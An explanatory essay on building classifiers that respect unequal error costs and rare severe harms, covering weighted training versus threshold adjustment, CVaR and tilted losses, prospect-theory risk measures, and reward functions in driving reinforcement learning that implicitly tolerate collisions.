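Scott shows that when a user minds one error more than the other, weighting the two halves of the logistic loss by the error costs makes it a sound substitute for the user's own loss. But this doesn't establish whether putting the costs into training or into the decision gets closer to the lowest possible cost with limited data and an imperfect optimiser.

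Adjusting ex post is also more convenient if the user changes the cost ratio, because the engineer only has to change the threshold instead of training the detector again with new weights. Weights can vary between training examples, just as a threshold can vary with the situation. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) compares ordinary training with training that weights every example by its own cost. It gives the usual argument for weighting, which is that if the evaluation counts errors by their cost, a loss that does the same should improve performance.

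### Chest X-rays and pictures of cats

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) call this argument the "aligned learning premise" and report that it failed in both applications they tested. The study is a working paper released in November 2025 through the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, and had not been peer reviewed.

Their main application was diagnosing disease from chest X-rays. They used 91,324 images from a public collection, each labelled with a single disease or with "no finding", and set aside 20 per cent for testing. They trained a 121-layer neural network for 40 epochs, or passes through the training images. They emphasised four diseases in turn, giving each 99 times the weight of every other class. These diseases ranged from pneumonia, at 0.3 per cent of the training images, to infiltration, at 10.5 per cent. In a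 further experiment, they weighted every class by the inverse of its frequency.

The other application used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. Autor and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer, a more recent kind of network, and gave the 99-to-1 weight to the hardest class in each collection, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100.

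They trained each network five times with the weighted loss and five times with the ordinary loss. They applied the formula above to the ordinary network's outputs, then scored both sets of outputs on the test images by weighted loss and classification utility. Weighted loss is the class-weighted cross-entropy that the weighted network was trained to minimise, so lower is better. Classification utility counts each correct answer in proportion to the weight of its class, so higher is better. The table gives the means over five runs.

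| Emphasised class | Weighted loss: weighted training | Weighted loss: ex post | Utility: weighted training | Utility: ex post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| All diseases, by inverse frequency | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
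| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Ex post adjustment gave a lower weighted loss in every row, even though the weighted network had been trained on that measure. For pneumonia, its mean loss was 7 per cent lower, and the worst of the five ex post runs (0.755) beat the best weighted run (0.796). The two sets of runs overlapped only for infiltration.

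The gains in utility are less consistent. Utility rose by about 6 per cent for pneumonia but didn't improve at all for cardiomegaly or infiltration. For cats, it rose by only 0.001 despite a 27 per cent fall in weighted loss. A better probability changes the diagnosis only if it moves a different class to the top, and most of the improvements evidently didn't. The case for ex post adjustment is therefore weaker than it looks from the loss figures for a user who acts on the diagnosis and never sees the probability.

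Developers still need to account for costs. Autor and colleagues also scored the ordinary pneumonia network without any adjustment, and it did worse on both measures than the network produced by weighted training.

The table reports each run's best result at any point in training, as judged on the test images, whereas a developer would have to choose a stopping point without seeing them. This favours both methods, and for pneumonia the adjusted network had the lower weighted loss at every epoch, so this choice probably doesn't explain the ranking. The utility figures are less reliable. If pneumonia is as rare in the test images as in the training images, the test set contains only about 55 cases, each with a weight of 99. Training five times shows how much the results depend on chance during training, but it doesn't add patients to the test set. Autor and colleagues also used published training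 settings, and a weighted network might do somewhat better with a learning rate chosen for it.

A bigger limitation for the pedestrian detector is that all of these tasks have many classes. Three of the four researchers had earlier studied pneumonia detection as a yes-or-no question and found effects that were statistically significant but economically small. They suggest that the problem grows with the task's complexity. A detector that only reports whether a pedestrian is present may therefore lose little from weighted training.

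### Does weighting weaken learning?

Autor and colleagues explain their results by dividing a classifier's work into learning and choosing. Learning means sorting cases into groups with different true frequencies, and choosing means turning each frequency into an output. They argue that weighting gives the right incentives for choosing but weakens the incentives for learning. "Incentive", a metaphor from economics, here means how much the loss falls when the model improves, which determines how strongly gradient descent drives that improvement.

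For example, suppose a detector outputs 0.5 for a group of scenes and could learn to split them into two equal groups, with pedestrians in 30 per cent of one and 70 per cent of the other. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the split would reduce the average loss from 0.693 to 0.611, or by 0.082. With weights in a ratio of 99 to 1, scaled to average one, it would reduce the loss from 0.056 to 0.053, a reduction about 25 times smaller. The weighted detector outputs 0.99 for all the scenes before the split, and would output 0.98 for the first group and 0.996 for the second after it. Multiplying both weights by 25 wouldn't help in practice, since the engineer would have to reduce the learning rate to compensate.

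The effect is real, but it can't be the whole explanation. A car with a 1 per cent threshold brakes whether the chance of a pedestrian is 30 or 70 per cent, so the learning that weighting discourages in this example doesn't directly help the user. The useful distinctions are near the threshold. If the detector takes scenes where pedestrians appear 1 per cent of the time and splits them into equal groups at 0.2 and 1.8 per cent, the weighted loss falls by 0.0041 and the ordinary loss by 0.0037, so weighting slightly increases the gain from learning a useful distinction. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting can strengthen the incentive at extreme probabilities, and say that weighted training might therefore be the better choice where the early learning is very easy.

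The account is more convincing with an extra assumption. A network uses the same internal features for all its cases, so features that help it separate 30 per cent from 70 per cent may also help it separate 0.2 per cent from 1.8 per cent. If they do, weighting could indirectly make the network worse at the harder distinction by reducing how much training emphasises the easier one. This seems plausible, but the experiments don't test it.

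Noise is another possible explanation. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of images in its ten classes, so with a weight of 99 the cats account for 92 per cent of the total weight. The training loss then depends mostly on a tenth of the images, and their peculiarities have more influence on the result. Autor and colleagues consider a related result from regression, where unnecessary weights make estimates less precise. They object that, if this were the explanation, the ordinary network should win even without adjustment, which it doesn't. But its unadjusted outputs estimate the true frequencies, while the weighted loss is lowest for the exaggerated ones, so they would score badly however precise they were. The objection therefore doesn't rule out noise. Varying both the weight and the amount of training data would help to separate this explanation from the one based on incentives.

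Other work makes a general rule look unlikely. Elkan conjectured in 2001 that putting costs into training makes little difference compared with putting them into the decision. According to Autor and colleagues, Vanderschueren and colleagues concluded in 2022 that including costs in the decision matters more than including them in training. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Learning in Neural Networks for Misclassification Cost Problems* (Volk and Singer, 2021) reports lower costs from a loss that changes during training. The algorithm groups validation examples with similar predicted probabilities and finds the decision threshold that would have given each group the lowest cost. If that threshold is 0.4 when the system uses 0.5, the algorithm multiplies the weight on negative examples in the group by 0.67 for the next epoch. The experiments used yes-or-no tasks and weights that respond to observed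 costs, so the result is compatible with fixed weights doing harm in tasks with many classes.

### Weights that fade during long training

Weighted training can also fail by having almost no effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs for 1,000 epochs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights changed how many test images the network labelled as dogs. By the end, the weights had no clear relationship to that number. After a majority vote over nine runs for each weighting, the differently weighted models agreed on 82 per cent of the test images on average.

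A flexible network can eventually classify every training image correctly, so it no longer has to trade one error against another. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the network's scores grow, and for a correctly classified image with a large score z, it is approximately e^(−z). Multiplying this loss by 99 has the same effect as reducing z by 4.6, which matters a lot when z is 3 but hardly at all when z is 300. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal theory of the effect. For a linear classifier, training converges to the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes, and counting a point 99 times doesn't move that boundary.

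Byrd and Lipton found that some common techniques preserve part of the weights' effect. These include stopping training early, batch normalisation (which rescales the signals inside the network) and L2 regularisation (which penalises large parameters). But under L2 regularisation, the influence of a 99-to-1 weight depends on the size of the penalty, which is unrelated to how bad a miss is. Discarding examples from one class changed the network's decisions even where weighting the loss didn't.

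The weights' effect can take a long time to fade. Developers typically fine-tuned the language model BERT for three or four epochs, but Byrd and Lipton had to train the most heavily weighted versions for more than 100 epochs before they settled. Fading doesn't explain the X-ray results, because those networks did best within the first ten epochs, when the weights still had an effect.

Later work showed that the problem depends on the loss. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replaced cross-entropy with a loss that falls more slowly when the score z is large, such as 1/z. Multiplying 1/z by 99 is the same as dividing z by 99, so the weight still has an effect however large z becomes. They trained networks past perfect training accuracy on data with ten times as many cats as dogs, and on photographs of faces in which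 some groups were rare. With weights, the new loss beat cross-entropy by as much as 9 per cent in test accuracy. Stopping training early helped with both losses, and cross-entropy on a balanced subset was also competitive.

The best weight in these experiments wasn't the obvious one. In Wang and colleagues' theory for linear models, the weight should grow with the cube of the imbalance between classes, so a 10-to-1 imbalance would call for a weight of about 1,000. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) analyses retraining only a network's last layer, with fewer features than examples, and finds that each class's error depends on the ratio of features to examples as well as on the weights. When a user states a cost ratio of 99, the engineer therefore has to check whether a weight of 99 produces the corresponding decisions.

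Long training can also make ex post adjustment less effective. If it pushes nearly all of a network's outputs very close to 0 or 1, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 changes few decisions. The engineer then has to recalibrate the outputs on images that weren't used in training, or stop training earlier.

### When training for the decision helps

Adjusting for error costs after training can only use distinctions that the model has learned. A model with limited capacity can't learn them all, and training it with an ordinary loss may lead it to learn the wrong ones.

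Suppose a detector can output only two probabilities. It meets equal numbers of three kinds of scene: open roads, with 2 pedestrians per 1,000 scenes; roads lined with parked cars, with 30; and crossings, with 600. It can group the roads with parked cars either with the open roads or with the crossings. Ordinary cross-entropy is lower if it groups them with the open roads, at 0.28 against 0.42. But the detector then outputs 0.016 for that group, so with a 1 per cent threshold the car brakes in every scene, causing 2,368 false alarms over 1,000 scenes of each kind. If the detector instead groups the roads with parked cars with the crossings, the car doesn't brake on open roads. It then misses 2 pedestrians and raises 1,370 false alarms. Counting each miss as 99 false alarms, as the 1 per cent threshold implies, this is equivalent to 1,568 false alarms.

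No threshold applied to the first grouping can match that. Class weights don't solve the problem either, because the first grouping also has the lower weighted cross-entropy. The engineer would have to train on the cost of the resulting decisions, which is called decision-focused learning. A detector that could output three probabilities wouldn't need this, because ordinary training with a 1 per cent threshold would also give a cost of 1,568.

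Training for the decision can also help when people act on only some of a model's predictions. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing AI for Teamwork*, study a person who can either accept a model's recommendation or solve the case alone. A correct decision is worth 1, a mistake costs β, and solving the case costs an extra λ in effort. If the person is right with probability a, accepting is worthwhile when the model's confidence is at least

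a − λ / (1 + β).

For a doctor who is always right, with β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the cut-off is 0.75. Raising the model's confidence in a correct diagnosis from 0.55 to 0.65 lowers its cross-entropy but doesn't help the doctor, who will examine the patient anyway. Bansal and colleagues therefore designed a loss based on team utility, the expected value of the final decision minus a penalty for the person's effort. This loss doesn't change with the model's confidence when that confidence is below the cut-off.

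They compared it with ordinary cross-entropy on two artificial datasets and four real ones, covering credit, reoffending and hospital care, and averaged the results over 150 runs. The largest gain came from a linear model on an artificial dataset they had built to illustrate the problem. Its accuracy fell by 16 percentage points, but team utility rose by 0.165, from 0.59. A small neural network gained only 0.008 on the same data, which fits the idea that a special loss is less necessary for flexible models. On the real datasets, the gains ranged from zero to 0.018.

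The flat part of the loss made training difficult. A new network is uncertain about every case, so its loss is constant and gradient descent has no slope to follow. Bansal and colleagues therefore had to start from a classifier they had already trained with cross-entropy. They also assumed that the person is equally accurate on every case, trusts the model's stated confidence and always makes the better choice between accepting the recommendation and solving the case alone. Someone who accepts too many recommendations could be worse off with a model that is less accurate below the cut-off.

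### What to compare before choosing

A team building a pedestrian detector should test at least four candidates on the same set of unseen roads:

- ordinary training with a threshold of 0.5, which shows the cost of ignoring the user's preferences
- ordinary training with calibrated probabilities and a threshold of 0.01
- weighted training with a threshold of 0.5
- weighted training with the outputs converted back into calibrated probabilities, and a threshold of 0.01

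Comparing the two weighted candidates shows whether a poor result comes from distorted outputs, which recalibration can fix, or from what the network failed to learn. If the detector has to run on a very small chip, or a person reviews some of its outputs, another candidate is worth adding. It starts from the ordinary network and is trained further on the cost of the final decision.

The team should judge the candidates by the total cost of their decisions, because the cardiomegaly results show that a lower weighted loss doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. It should tune each candidate the same amount and make the final comparison on roads it didn't use to choose learning rates or stopping points.

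The test should also reflect how often pedestrians appear where the car will drive. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives a decision rule that adjusts for both this frequency and the error costs. Suppose pedestrians appear in 1 per cent of the training scenes but 3 per cent of scenes in a city centre, and otherwise look the same. The odds that any given image contains a pedestrian are then about three times as high, so an output of 0.005 becomes 0.015 and the car should brake.

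Rare errors make small differences hard to measure. In the earlier test, a single extra miss would have raised detector B's cost by 20 per cent, from 498 to 597. A team would therefore need far more than 100 pedestrians to detect an improvement of 7 per cent. It should also repeat the comparison with other plausible cost ratios, such as 20 and 500. If the results are close, ex post adjustment is a good choice because a threshold is easy to change.

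## Average loss and rare severe harm

A cost matrix records how bad each outcome is, but training and decision thresholds use those costs to minimise an average. Suppose a cautious driving system, A, has a loss of 1 on every trip, while system B has no loss on 99.9 per cent of trips and a loss of 900 on the rest. B has the lower average loss, 0.9 against 1, so any method that minimises the average will select it. Many people would choose A, even if they agreed with these figures.

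The difference between A and B depends partly on how many trips someone is responsible for. Over 1,000 trips, A loses 1,000. B has a 37 per cent chance of losing nothing, a 37 per cent chance of losing 900 and a 26 per cent chance of losing 1,800 or more. Over a million independent trips, B's total will almost certainly be within 10 per cent of 900,000, so the variation hardly matters to a fleet operator who pays for the damage. But the passengers on a trip that goes wrong still bear the full harm of their injuries, however many trips the operator runs.

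Holland and Tanabe (2023), in *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk*, point out that the mean is only one property of a loss distribution. They suggest that developers ask what makes a distribution desirable instead of assuming that a small mean is enough.

### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases, where the user chooses α. With α = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst possible loss. Over the worst 1 per cent of trips, A's average loss is 1. Disasters make up a tenth of B's worst 1 per cent, so B's average loss there is 90.

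Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, give a formula that works for any loss distribution:

CVaR_α(L) = min over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / α }.

Here t acts as a cut-off between ordinary losses and bad ones. For B, the cut-off that gives the lowest result is zero, with 0 + 0.9/0.01 = 90. A cut-off of 100 would give 100 + 0.8/0.01 = 180. A common shorthand defines CVaR as the mean of all losses at or above the value at risk, which is the smallest value that the loss stays at or below in at least a fraction 1 − α of cases. B's value at risk is zero and every trip has a loss of at least zero, so the shorthand wrongly gives 0.9, the plain mean, instead of 90.

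During training, the algorithm adjusts t together with the model's parameters. Examples with losses below t do not affect the parameters, while those above it count 1/α times. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) defines CVaR equivalently as the highest mean loss that reweighting the cases can produce if no case counts more than 1/α times. With α at 1 per cent, B's disasters count 100 times, which raises their share from 0.1 to 10 per cent, so their loss of 900 contributes 90 to the mean.

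The user also has to decide what counts as a case. If a case is a year of 1,000 trips, B averages about 4,000 over its worst 1 per cent of years, against 1,000 for A, so B looks 4 times as bad as A instead of 90 times. For a fleet that makes a million trips a year, B's figure is about 977,000, better than A's 1,000,000. These calculations assume that trips are independent. A software fault that caused accidents across the whole fleet on the same day would make B's worst years far worse.

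CVaR doesn't remove the need to weight errors by the harm they do. In *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021), Zhai, Dan and colleagues show that if every error has a loss of 1, CVaR equals the error rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 1. So among classifiers that always give the same answer to the same image, the one with the fewest errors also has the lowest CVaR. Zhai and colleagues avoid this result by choosing at random among several models for each prediction. Suppose five models are each 90 per cent accurate and at least four of them are right on every image. With α at 10 per cent, CVaR falls from 1 for a single model to 0.2 for the random choice. In a pedestrian detector, this would spread the chance of being missed more evenly, but the expected number of people missed would stay the same.

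Applying CVaR to cross-entropy has a different problem. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) proves that minimising the tail of such a loss generally pulls a model's outputs away from the true probabilities. In the paper's example, the cut-off t is 0.5 and the true probabilities of two classes are 0.8 and 0.2, but the best outputs are 0.61 and 0.39. An output of 0.61 for the likely class brings its loss down to the cut-off, so raising that output further has no benefit. By the same calculation, a detector with that cut-off would output 0.39 for every scene with a true pedestrian frequency between 0 and 39 per cent, and a car with a 1 per cent braking threshold would brake in all of them. The tail of cross-entropy contains the examples whose correct labels the model gave the lowest probabilities, which aren't necessarily the most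 harmful examples.

A tail measure therefore makes more sense when applied to the costs of decisions. *Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021) uses CVaR to choose the decision threshold of a system that reads mammograms. A missed cancer can lead to a malpractice payment of about $1 million, while a false positive costs about $1,200 in follow-up care. In the paper's case study, the most accurate threshold had a CVaR 77 per cent higher than the CVaR-minimising threshold in screening, and 297 per cent higher in diagnostic use. But accuracy ignores costs, so a threshold that minimised expected cost might close much of the gap. The percentages don't show how much CVaR improves on that threshold.

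### Tilted losses and robust training

CVaR has a sharp boundary between cases that count and cases that don't. An exponentially tilted loss instead increases the influence of each case smoothly with its size. Holland (2022), in *Flexible risk design using bi-directional dispersion*, gives it as

(1/γ) log E[exp(γL)],

where the user sets the tilt γ. As *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) explains, a tilt of zero recovers the average loss, and a very large positive tilt recovers the maximum. A's tilted loss is always 1. B's is 1.46 with γ = 0.001 and 221 with γ = 0.01.

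The right γ depends on the unit of loss, so someone who changes the unit has to change γ as well. If the user multiplied every loss by 10, CVaR would also rise tenfold, and the ratio between B's CVaR and A's would stay the same. But with γ still at 0.001, B's tilted loss would be about 2,200 and A's would be 10, so the ratio between them would rise from 1.5 to 220.

Distributionally robust training guards against wrong frequencies in the training data. The algorithm minimises the highest expected loss over all distributions within a certain distance of the data, and the user sets the distance. With one common measure, half the chi-squared divergence, a distance of 0.04 is enough to include a distribution in which B's disasters are ten times as common, and B's robust loss is then 9. CVaR also takes the worst case over a set of reweighted distributions, but the user limits the weight of each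 case instead of the overall distance.

An engineer can also use a different measure for each type of error. *Risk-Averse Classification* (2018) includes loss functions that use the mean for one class and a risk-averse measure for the other. For a pedestrian detector, that could mean averaging the loss from false alarms while giving extra weight to the worst misses.

### A measure taken from human behaviour

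CVaR and tilting require the user to choose a number that few people have an intuition for. *On Human-Aligned Risk Minimization* (Liu, Prasad and Ravikumar, 2019) instead takes the shape of the risk measure from cumulative prospect theory, an account by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman of how people choose under uncertainty. In the full theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, give losses more weight than equal gains, and give too much weight to small probabilities of extreme outcomes. The paper uses only the third component.

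Their method ranks the training examples by loss. If F is the fraction of examples whose loss is no larger than a given example's, the algorithm multiplies that example's loss by the slope at F of the curve

w(F) = F + [3(1 − b)/(a² − a + 1)] × [F³ − (a + 1)F² + aF].

The parameter a is the point at which w(F) = F, and b controls the curvature, with b = 1 giving the ordinary mean. For their experiments on real data, Liu and colleagues set a to 0.5 and b to 0.3, which gives the largest losses a weight of 2.4 and the middle ones a weight of 0.3. With these settings, driving system A has a risk of 1 and B a risk of about 2.2, so the measure ranks A as less risky. But this curve multiplies a probability by at most 2.4, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's original function for losses would multiply a 1-in-1,000 probability by about 8. The method is therefore much less risk-averse about very rare disasters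 than the human behaviour it is based on.

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments, all on how performance varies between groups:

- On 2,000 artificial examples, 5 per cent of which followed a different rule from the rest, their method had a lower loss on the minority than ordinary training did. CVaR with a small α did better still on the minority, but worse on the majority.
- On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, their method made more errors overall, but its worst error rates were more similar across demographic attributes.
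- On photographs of faces, a network that classified gender was 87.5 per cent accurate with their method and 87.7 per cent accurate with ordinary training. The difference between racial groups in how often the network gave a particular answer shrank from 8.8 to 8.3 percentage points.

The last improvement is about a quarter of the standard deviation across ten runs, so it could easily be chance.

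NeurIPS (2019) accepted the paper and published its reviews. One reviewer asked why a human measure of risk should be the gold standard for fairness, given how badly people handle randomness. Another described the effects as small and noisy, and couldn't see why avoiding large losses would necessarily help minorities. The third said the paper lacked the "human" in human risk minimisation, because nobody had checked whether the weighted losses matched what people value. NeurIPS summarised the reviews by calling it a borderline paper with interesting contributions. The missing check is the most serious problem for anyone who wants to represent a user's attitude to risk. None of the experiments tested which model people preferred, and none involved rare severe harm.

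The third reviewer also asked why the method gives extra weight to unusually good outcomes, and whether CVaR would be enough. With a = 0.5, the smallest losses have the same weight as the largest, 2.4. Training a pedestrian detector this way would give extra weight to clear, empty roads that it already handles almost perfectly, which no user is likely to want. Lowering a to 0.1 would give the largest losses a weight of 3.1 and the smallest 1.2, but the engineer would then be choosing the curve for its results instead of copying people.

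### Whether severity is already in the costs

Liu and colleagues write that machine learning follows expected-utility theory because it minimises expected losses. In that theory, a rational person gives each outcome a number for how good or bad it is, and chooses the option with the best probability-weighted average. These numbers don't have to be proportional to money or to a training loss. In Liu and colleagues' example, one model loses 100 with a probability of 5 per cent and nothing otherwise, while another always loses 5.01. They say that the first model, with its mean loss of 5, is better under expected-utility theory, and the second is better under prospect theory. But a person following expected-utility theory would also choose the second if harm to them grew with the square of the loss, because the average harm would be 500 for the first model and about 25 for the second.

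An expected-utility theorist would therefore say that severity belongs in the costs. The means are equal when B's disaster is 1,000 times as bad as A's routine loss, so anyone who prefers A to B must think the disaster is worse than that. On this view, the figure of 900 was too low, and the user should correct it. Keeping 900 and adding an aversion to the tail would count severity twice if 900 was already the full cost. With α at 1 per cent, for example, a system that loses 89 on every trip has a lower CVaR than B. If each unit of loss were an equally bad injury, choosing that system would mean accepting 89,000 injuries over 1,000 trips to avoid an expected 900.

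CVaR can also hide a difference between A and B. Suppose 2 per cent of trips end with a loss of 1,000 that neither system can prevent, and the other trips go as before. The worst 1 per cent now consists entirely of those unpreventable losses, so A and B have the same CVaR. According to expected-utility theory, a hazard that is identical under both options shouldn't affect the choice between them.

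Tilted losses are easier to reconcile with the theory. Tilted loss ranks systems in the same order as the mean of exp(γL), so a positive tilt has the same effect as making the losses rise more steeply. This counts severity twice only if the original losses already accounted for it in full.

The costs assigned to outcomes are often incomplete. A company that can afford to lose 1 on each of 900 trips may go bankrupt if it loses 900 at once, and a cost in dollars doesn't include the bankruptcy. A user may also accept that 900 is the full cost and still prefer the system with only small losses, because they value a guarantee that nothing terrible will happen. Expected-utility theorists consider that preference irrational, while their opponents deny that rational choice requires averaging. Data about the two systems can't settle that disagreement. For most engineering decisions, though, it seems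 better to correct the costs first, since other people can inspect and challenge a claim that a disaster is 2,000 times as bad as a delay. A tail measure, which scores a system by its worst outcomes, is more useful when nobody can put a credible cost on those outcomes, though a user might then prefer to limit how often they may happen.

Prospect theory describes how people choose rather than how they ought to, so it doesn't help to decide whether extra aversion is justified. Someone who treats a 1-in-1,000 risk as if it were 8 in 1,000 may dread the outcome, or may just be bad at judging small probabilities. A machine should take the dread into account but has no reason to copy the misjudgement. *Deep CPT-RL* (2021) calls human risk processing "imperfect" but defends copying it because it takes account of rare but consequential events. Larger penalties or CVaR can do that too, without the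 distorted probabilities. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* uses prospect theory more modestly, to help robots predict the people around them. For example, people tend to take a certain $100 over an 80 per cent chance of $130, although the gamble is worth $104 on average. A self-driving car could use such a model to predict whether a pedestrian will risk crossing, without adopting the pedestrian's attitude to risk.

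### Estimating a tail from a few events

Whichever measure the user chooses, engineers have to estimate it from a limited number of trips. If they test B on 1,000 trips, they have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no disasters. In that case, B's estimated CVaR is zero and B looks better than A on every measure. They would need about 3,000 trips for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one disaster.

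Mansouri shows that with n records and losses of at most M, changing one record can move the estimated CVaR by as much as M/(nα). On 10,000 test trips with α at 1 per cent, each disaster adds 9 to B's estimated CVaR. The test will probably include about 10 disasters, give or take 3, so the estimate will typically fall between 60 and 120. B's estimated mean is just as uncertain in relative terms, because all of B's losses come from disasters. For systems that also make many small errors, the mean is easier to estimate than CVaR, because every trip provides information about the mean but only about nα trips provide information about the tail.

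The problem is worse when there is no clear upper limit on the loss. Mulumudi and colleagues prove that the error guarantee for CVaR training grows in proportion to 1/α, and that no method can improve on this without stronger assumptions. Halving the guaranteed error takes about four times as much data if the losses have finite variance, and about eight times as much if only their moments up to order 1.5 are finite. They also construct a case in which one model is truly better than another, but changing a single observation can reverse the choice between them. The probability of this falls only slowly as the dataset grows.

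Tilted losses have a similar weakness. The error bound in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) contains the factor (exp(γM) − 1)/γ, where γ is a positive tilt and M is the maximum loss. When M is 900, this factor is about 900 for γ close to zero, 1,460 for γ = 0.001 and 810,000 for γ = 0.01. Actual errors may be much smaller than the bound, but a strong tilt leaves the engineer with almost no guarantee.

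Labelling errors also cause trouble, because a wrongly labelled image tends to have a high loss. If 0.5 per cent of the labels are wrong and α is 1 per cent, they could make up half of the tail. *A Model-Based Method for Minimizing CVaR and Beyond* (2023) reports poor average accuracy for some classifiers trained on CVaR, and suggests that a few outliers may be responsible. Engineers should therefore look at the examples in the tail before training on it.

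Löhr and colleagues propose a method that allows for uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. For each new case, it counts similar training examples, finds all the probabilities reasonably compatible with them, and chooses the prediction with the lowest tail loss under the worst of those probabilities. Suppose none of the similar examples contains a pedestrian, and the user accepts any probability that makes the data at least 5 per cent as likely as the best-fitting probability does. The highest accepted frequency of pedestrians is then 26 per cent with the equivalent of 10 similar examples and 0.3 per cent with 1,000. A car that brakes when this frequency exceeds 1 per cent would brake in the scene with 10 similar examples and drive on in the more familiar one.

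Löhr and colleagues report that in their experiments on classification, shifted data and reinforcement learning, the method avoided catastrophic decisions and gave up little average performance. The work is a preprint from October 2026, so other groups have had no time to test it. The method's caution also depends on the network representing unfamiliar scenes differently from its training data. If the network represents a person lying in the road much like the plastic bags it was trained on, the method will find plenty of similar examples and the car will drive on.

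## Risk tolerance hidden in driving reward functions

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for each one. A driving program might gain 2 points for every kilometre of progress and lose 100 for a collision. The learning algorithm searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards over a drive. With these rewards, 50 kilometres of progress make up for one collision, so the designer has set a tolerance for collision risk without having to state it.

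In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues, mainly from Bosch and the University of Texas at Austin, worked out what such weights imply in published research. They surveyed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and examined 10 in detail. Only one of the 10 thoroughly described its reward function and the conditions around it, so the team asked the other researchers for the missing details. The study proposes eight checks, and the two that reveal most about risk need only arithmetic, so anyone can apply them to another reward function.

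### Crashing halfway or staying parked

The first check compares a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Almost everyone would prefer the second, so if the crash has the higher return, the reward function has a serious flaw.

The calculation was possible for nine of the 10 papers (in the tenth, a collision appeared to be impossible). In seven of those nine, the crash had the higher return. The table shows estimated returns for five of the nine. Its last two rows are the reward functions for which the crash did not have the higher return.

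| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in CARLA, a driving simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Motorway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

(For a crash in the crowd, the study's appendix prints −515.71, but its formula gives −2,342, which also matches its final result.)

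The CARLA reward function gave 1 point per metre of progress and deducted 0.00002 points for total collision damage, so the penalty for wrecking the car was smaller than the reward for moving forward a tenth of a millimetre. In the roundabout task, the car lost 10 points for a collision, but it could earn that many in 0.2 seconds of driving.

A program trained on these rewards still has an incentive to avoid crashing, because a crash ends the drive and forfeits the rest of the points. But it has no incentive to stay parked when it can't drive safely, because even a program certain to crash on every trip would get a higher return by driving.

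Penalties for delay can have a similar effect. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car stuck behind an obstacle that can get a higher return by hitting it than by waiting. The intersection reward function deducts 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a collision, so a blocked car would lose fewer points by crashing than by waiting for more than 200 seconds. Only the time limit on each drive, 20 or 60 seconds, prevents this.

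### From rewards to kilometres per collision

A reward function can rank the two drives correctly and still give far too little weight to collisions. The second check therefore asks how reliable a driver has to be before driving has a higher expected return than staying parked. Let p be the probability of completing the drive, and G the return. The two options are equally good when

G(idle) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash),

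which gives

p = [G(idle) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)].

Take the reward function from the start of this section, a 5-kilometre trip and a return of zero for a parked car. A completed trip earns 10 points. A crash halfway earns 5 points for progress and loses 100, for a return of −95. The indifference point is p = 95/105, or 0.905, which means 9.5 completed trips for every crash. Those trips cover 47.5 kilometres and the crashed one covers 2.5, so the car drives 50 kilometres per collision. For a trip of length d, the general formula is

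kilometres per collision = [p / (1 − p) + 0.5] × d.

When the reward rises steadily with distance and a parked car gets nothing, this simplifies to the collision penalty divided by the reward per kilometre, here 100/2. A designer who wanted at least a million kilometres between collisions would need a penalty of 2 million points.

This is equivalent to the decision threshold from the cost matrix. The car should stay parked if the probability of a crash exceeds 1 − p, or 9.5 per cent.

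For the two reward functions that passed the first check, Knox and colleagues calculated indifference points of 0.11 kilometres per collision at the intersection and 1.02 in the crowd. They compared these with the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group with the most crashes per kilometre, and with a rough estimate for drunk drivers of that age. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions, the one for the crowd task, would favour deploying a driver who crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers.

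### How far the comparison can be trusted

One of the nine tasks was a racing video game, which shouldn't be judged by real-world safety. The figure for drunk teenagers is also rough. It comes from multiplying the crash risk of ordinary teenage drivers by 37, the estimated effect of a blood alcohol concentration of at least 0.08. It also counts only collisions reported to the police, while a simulator can count every bump.

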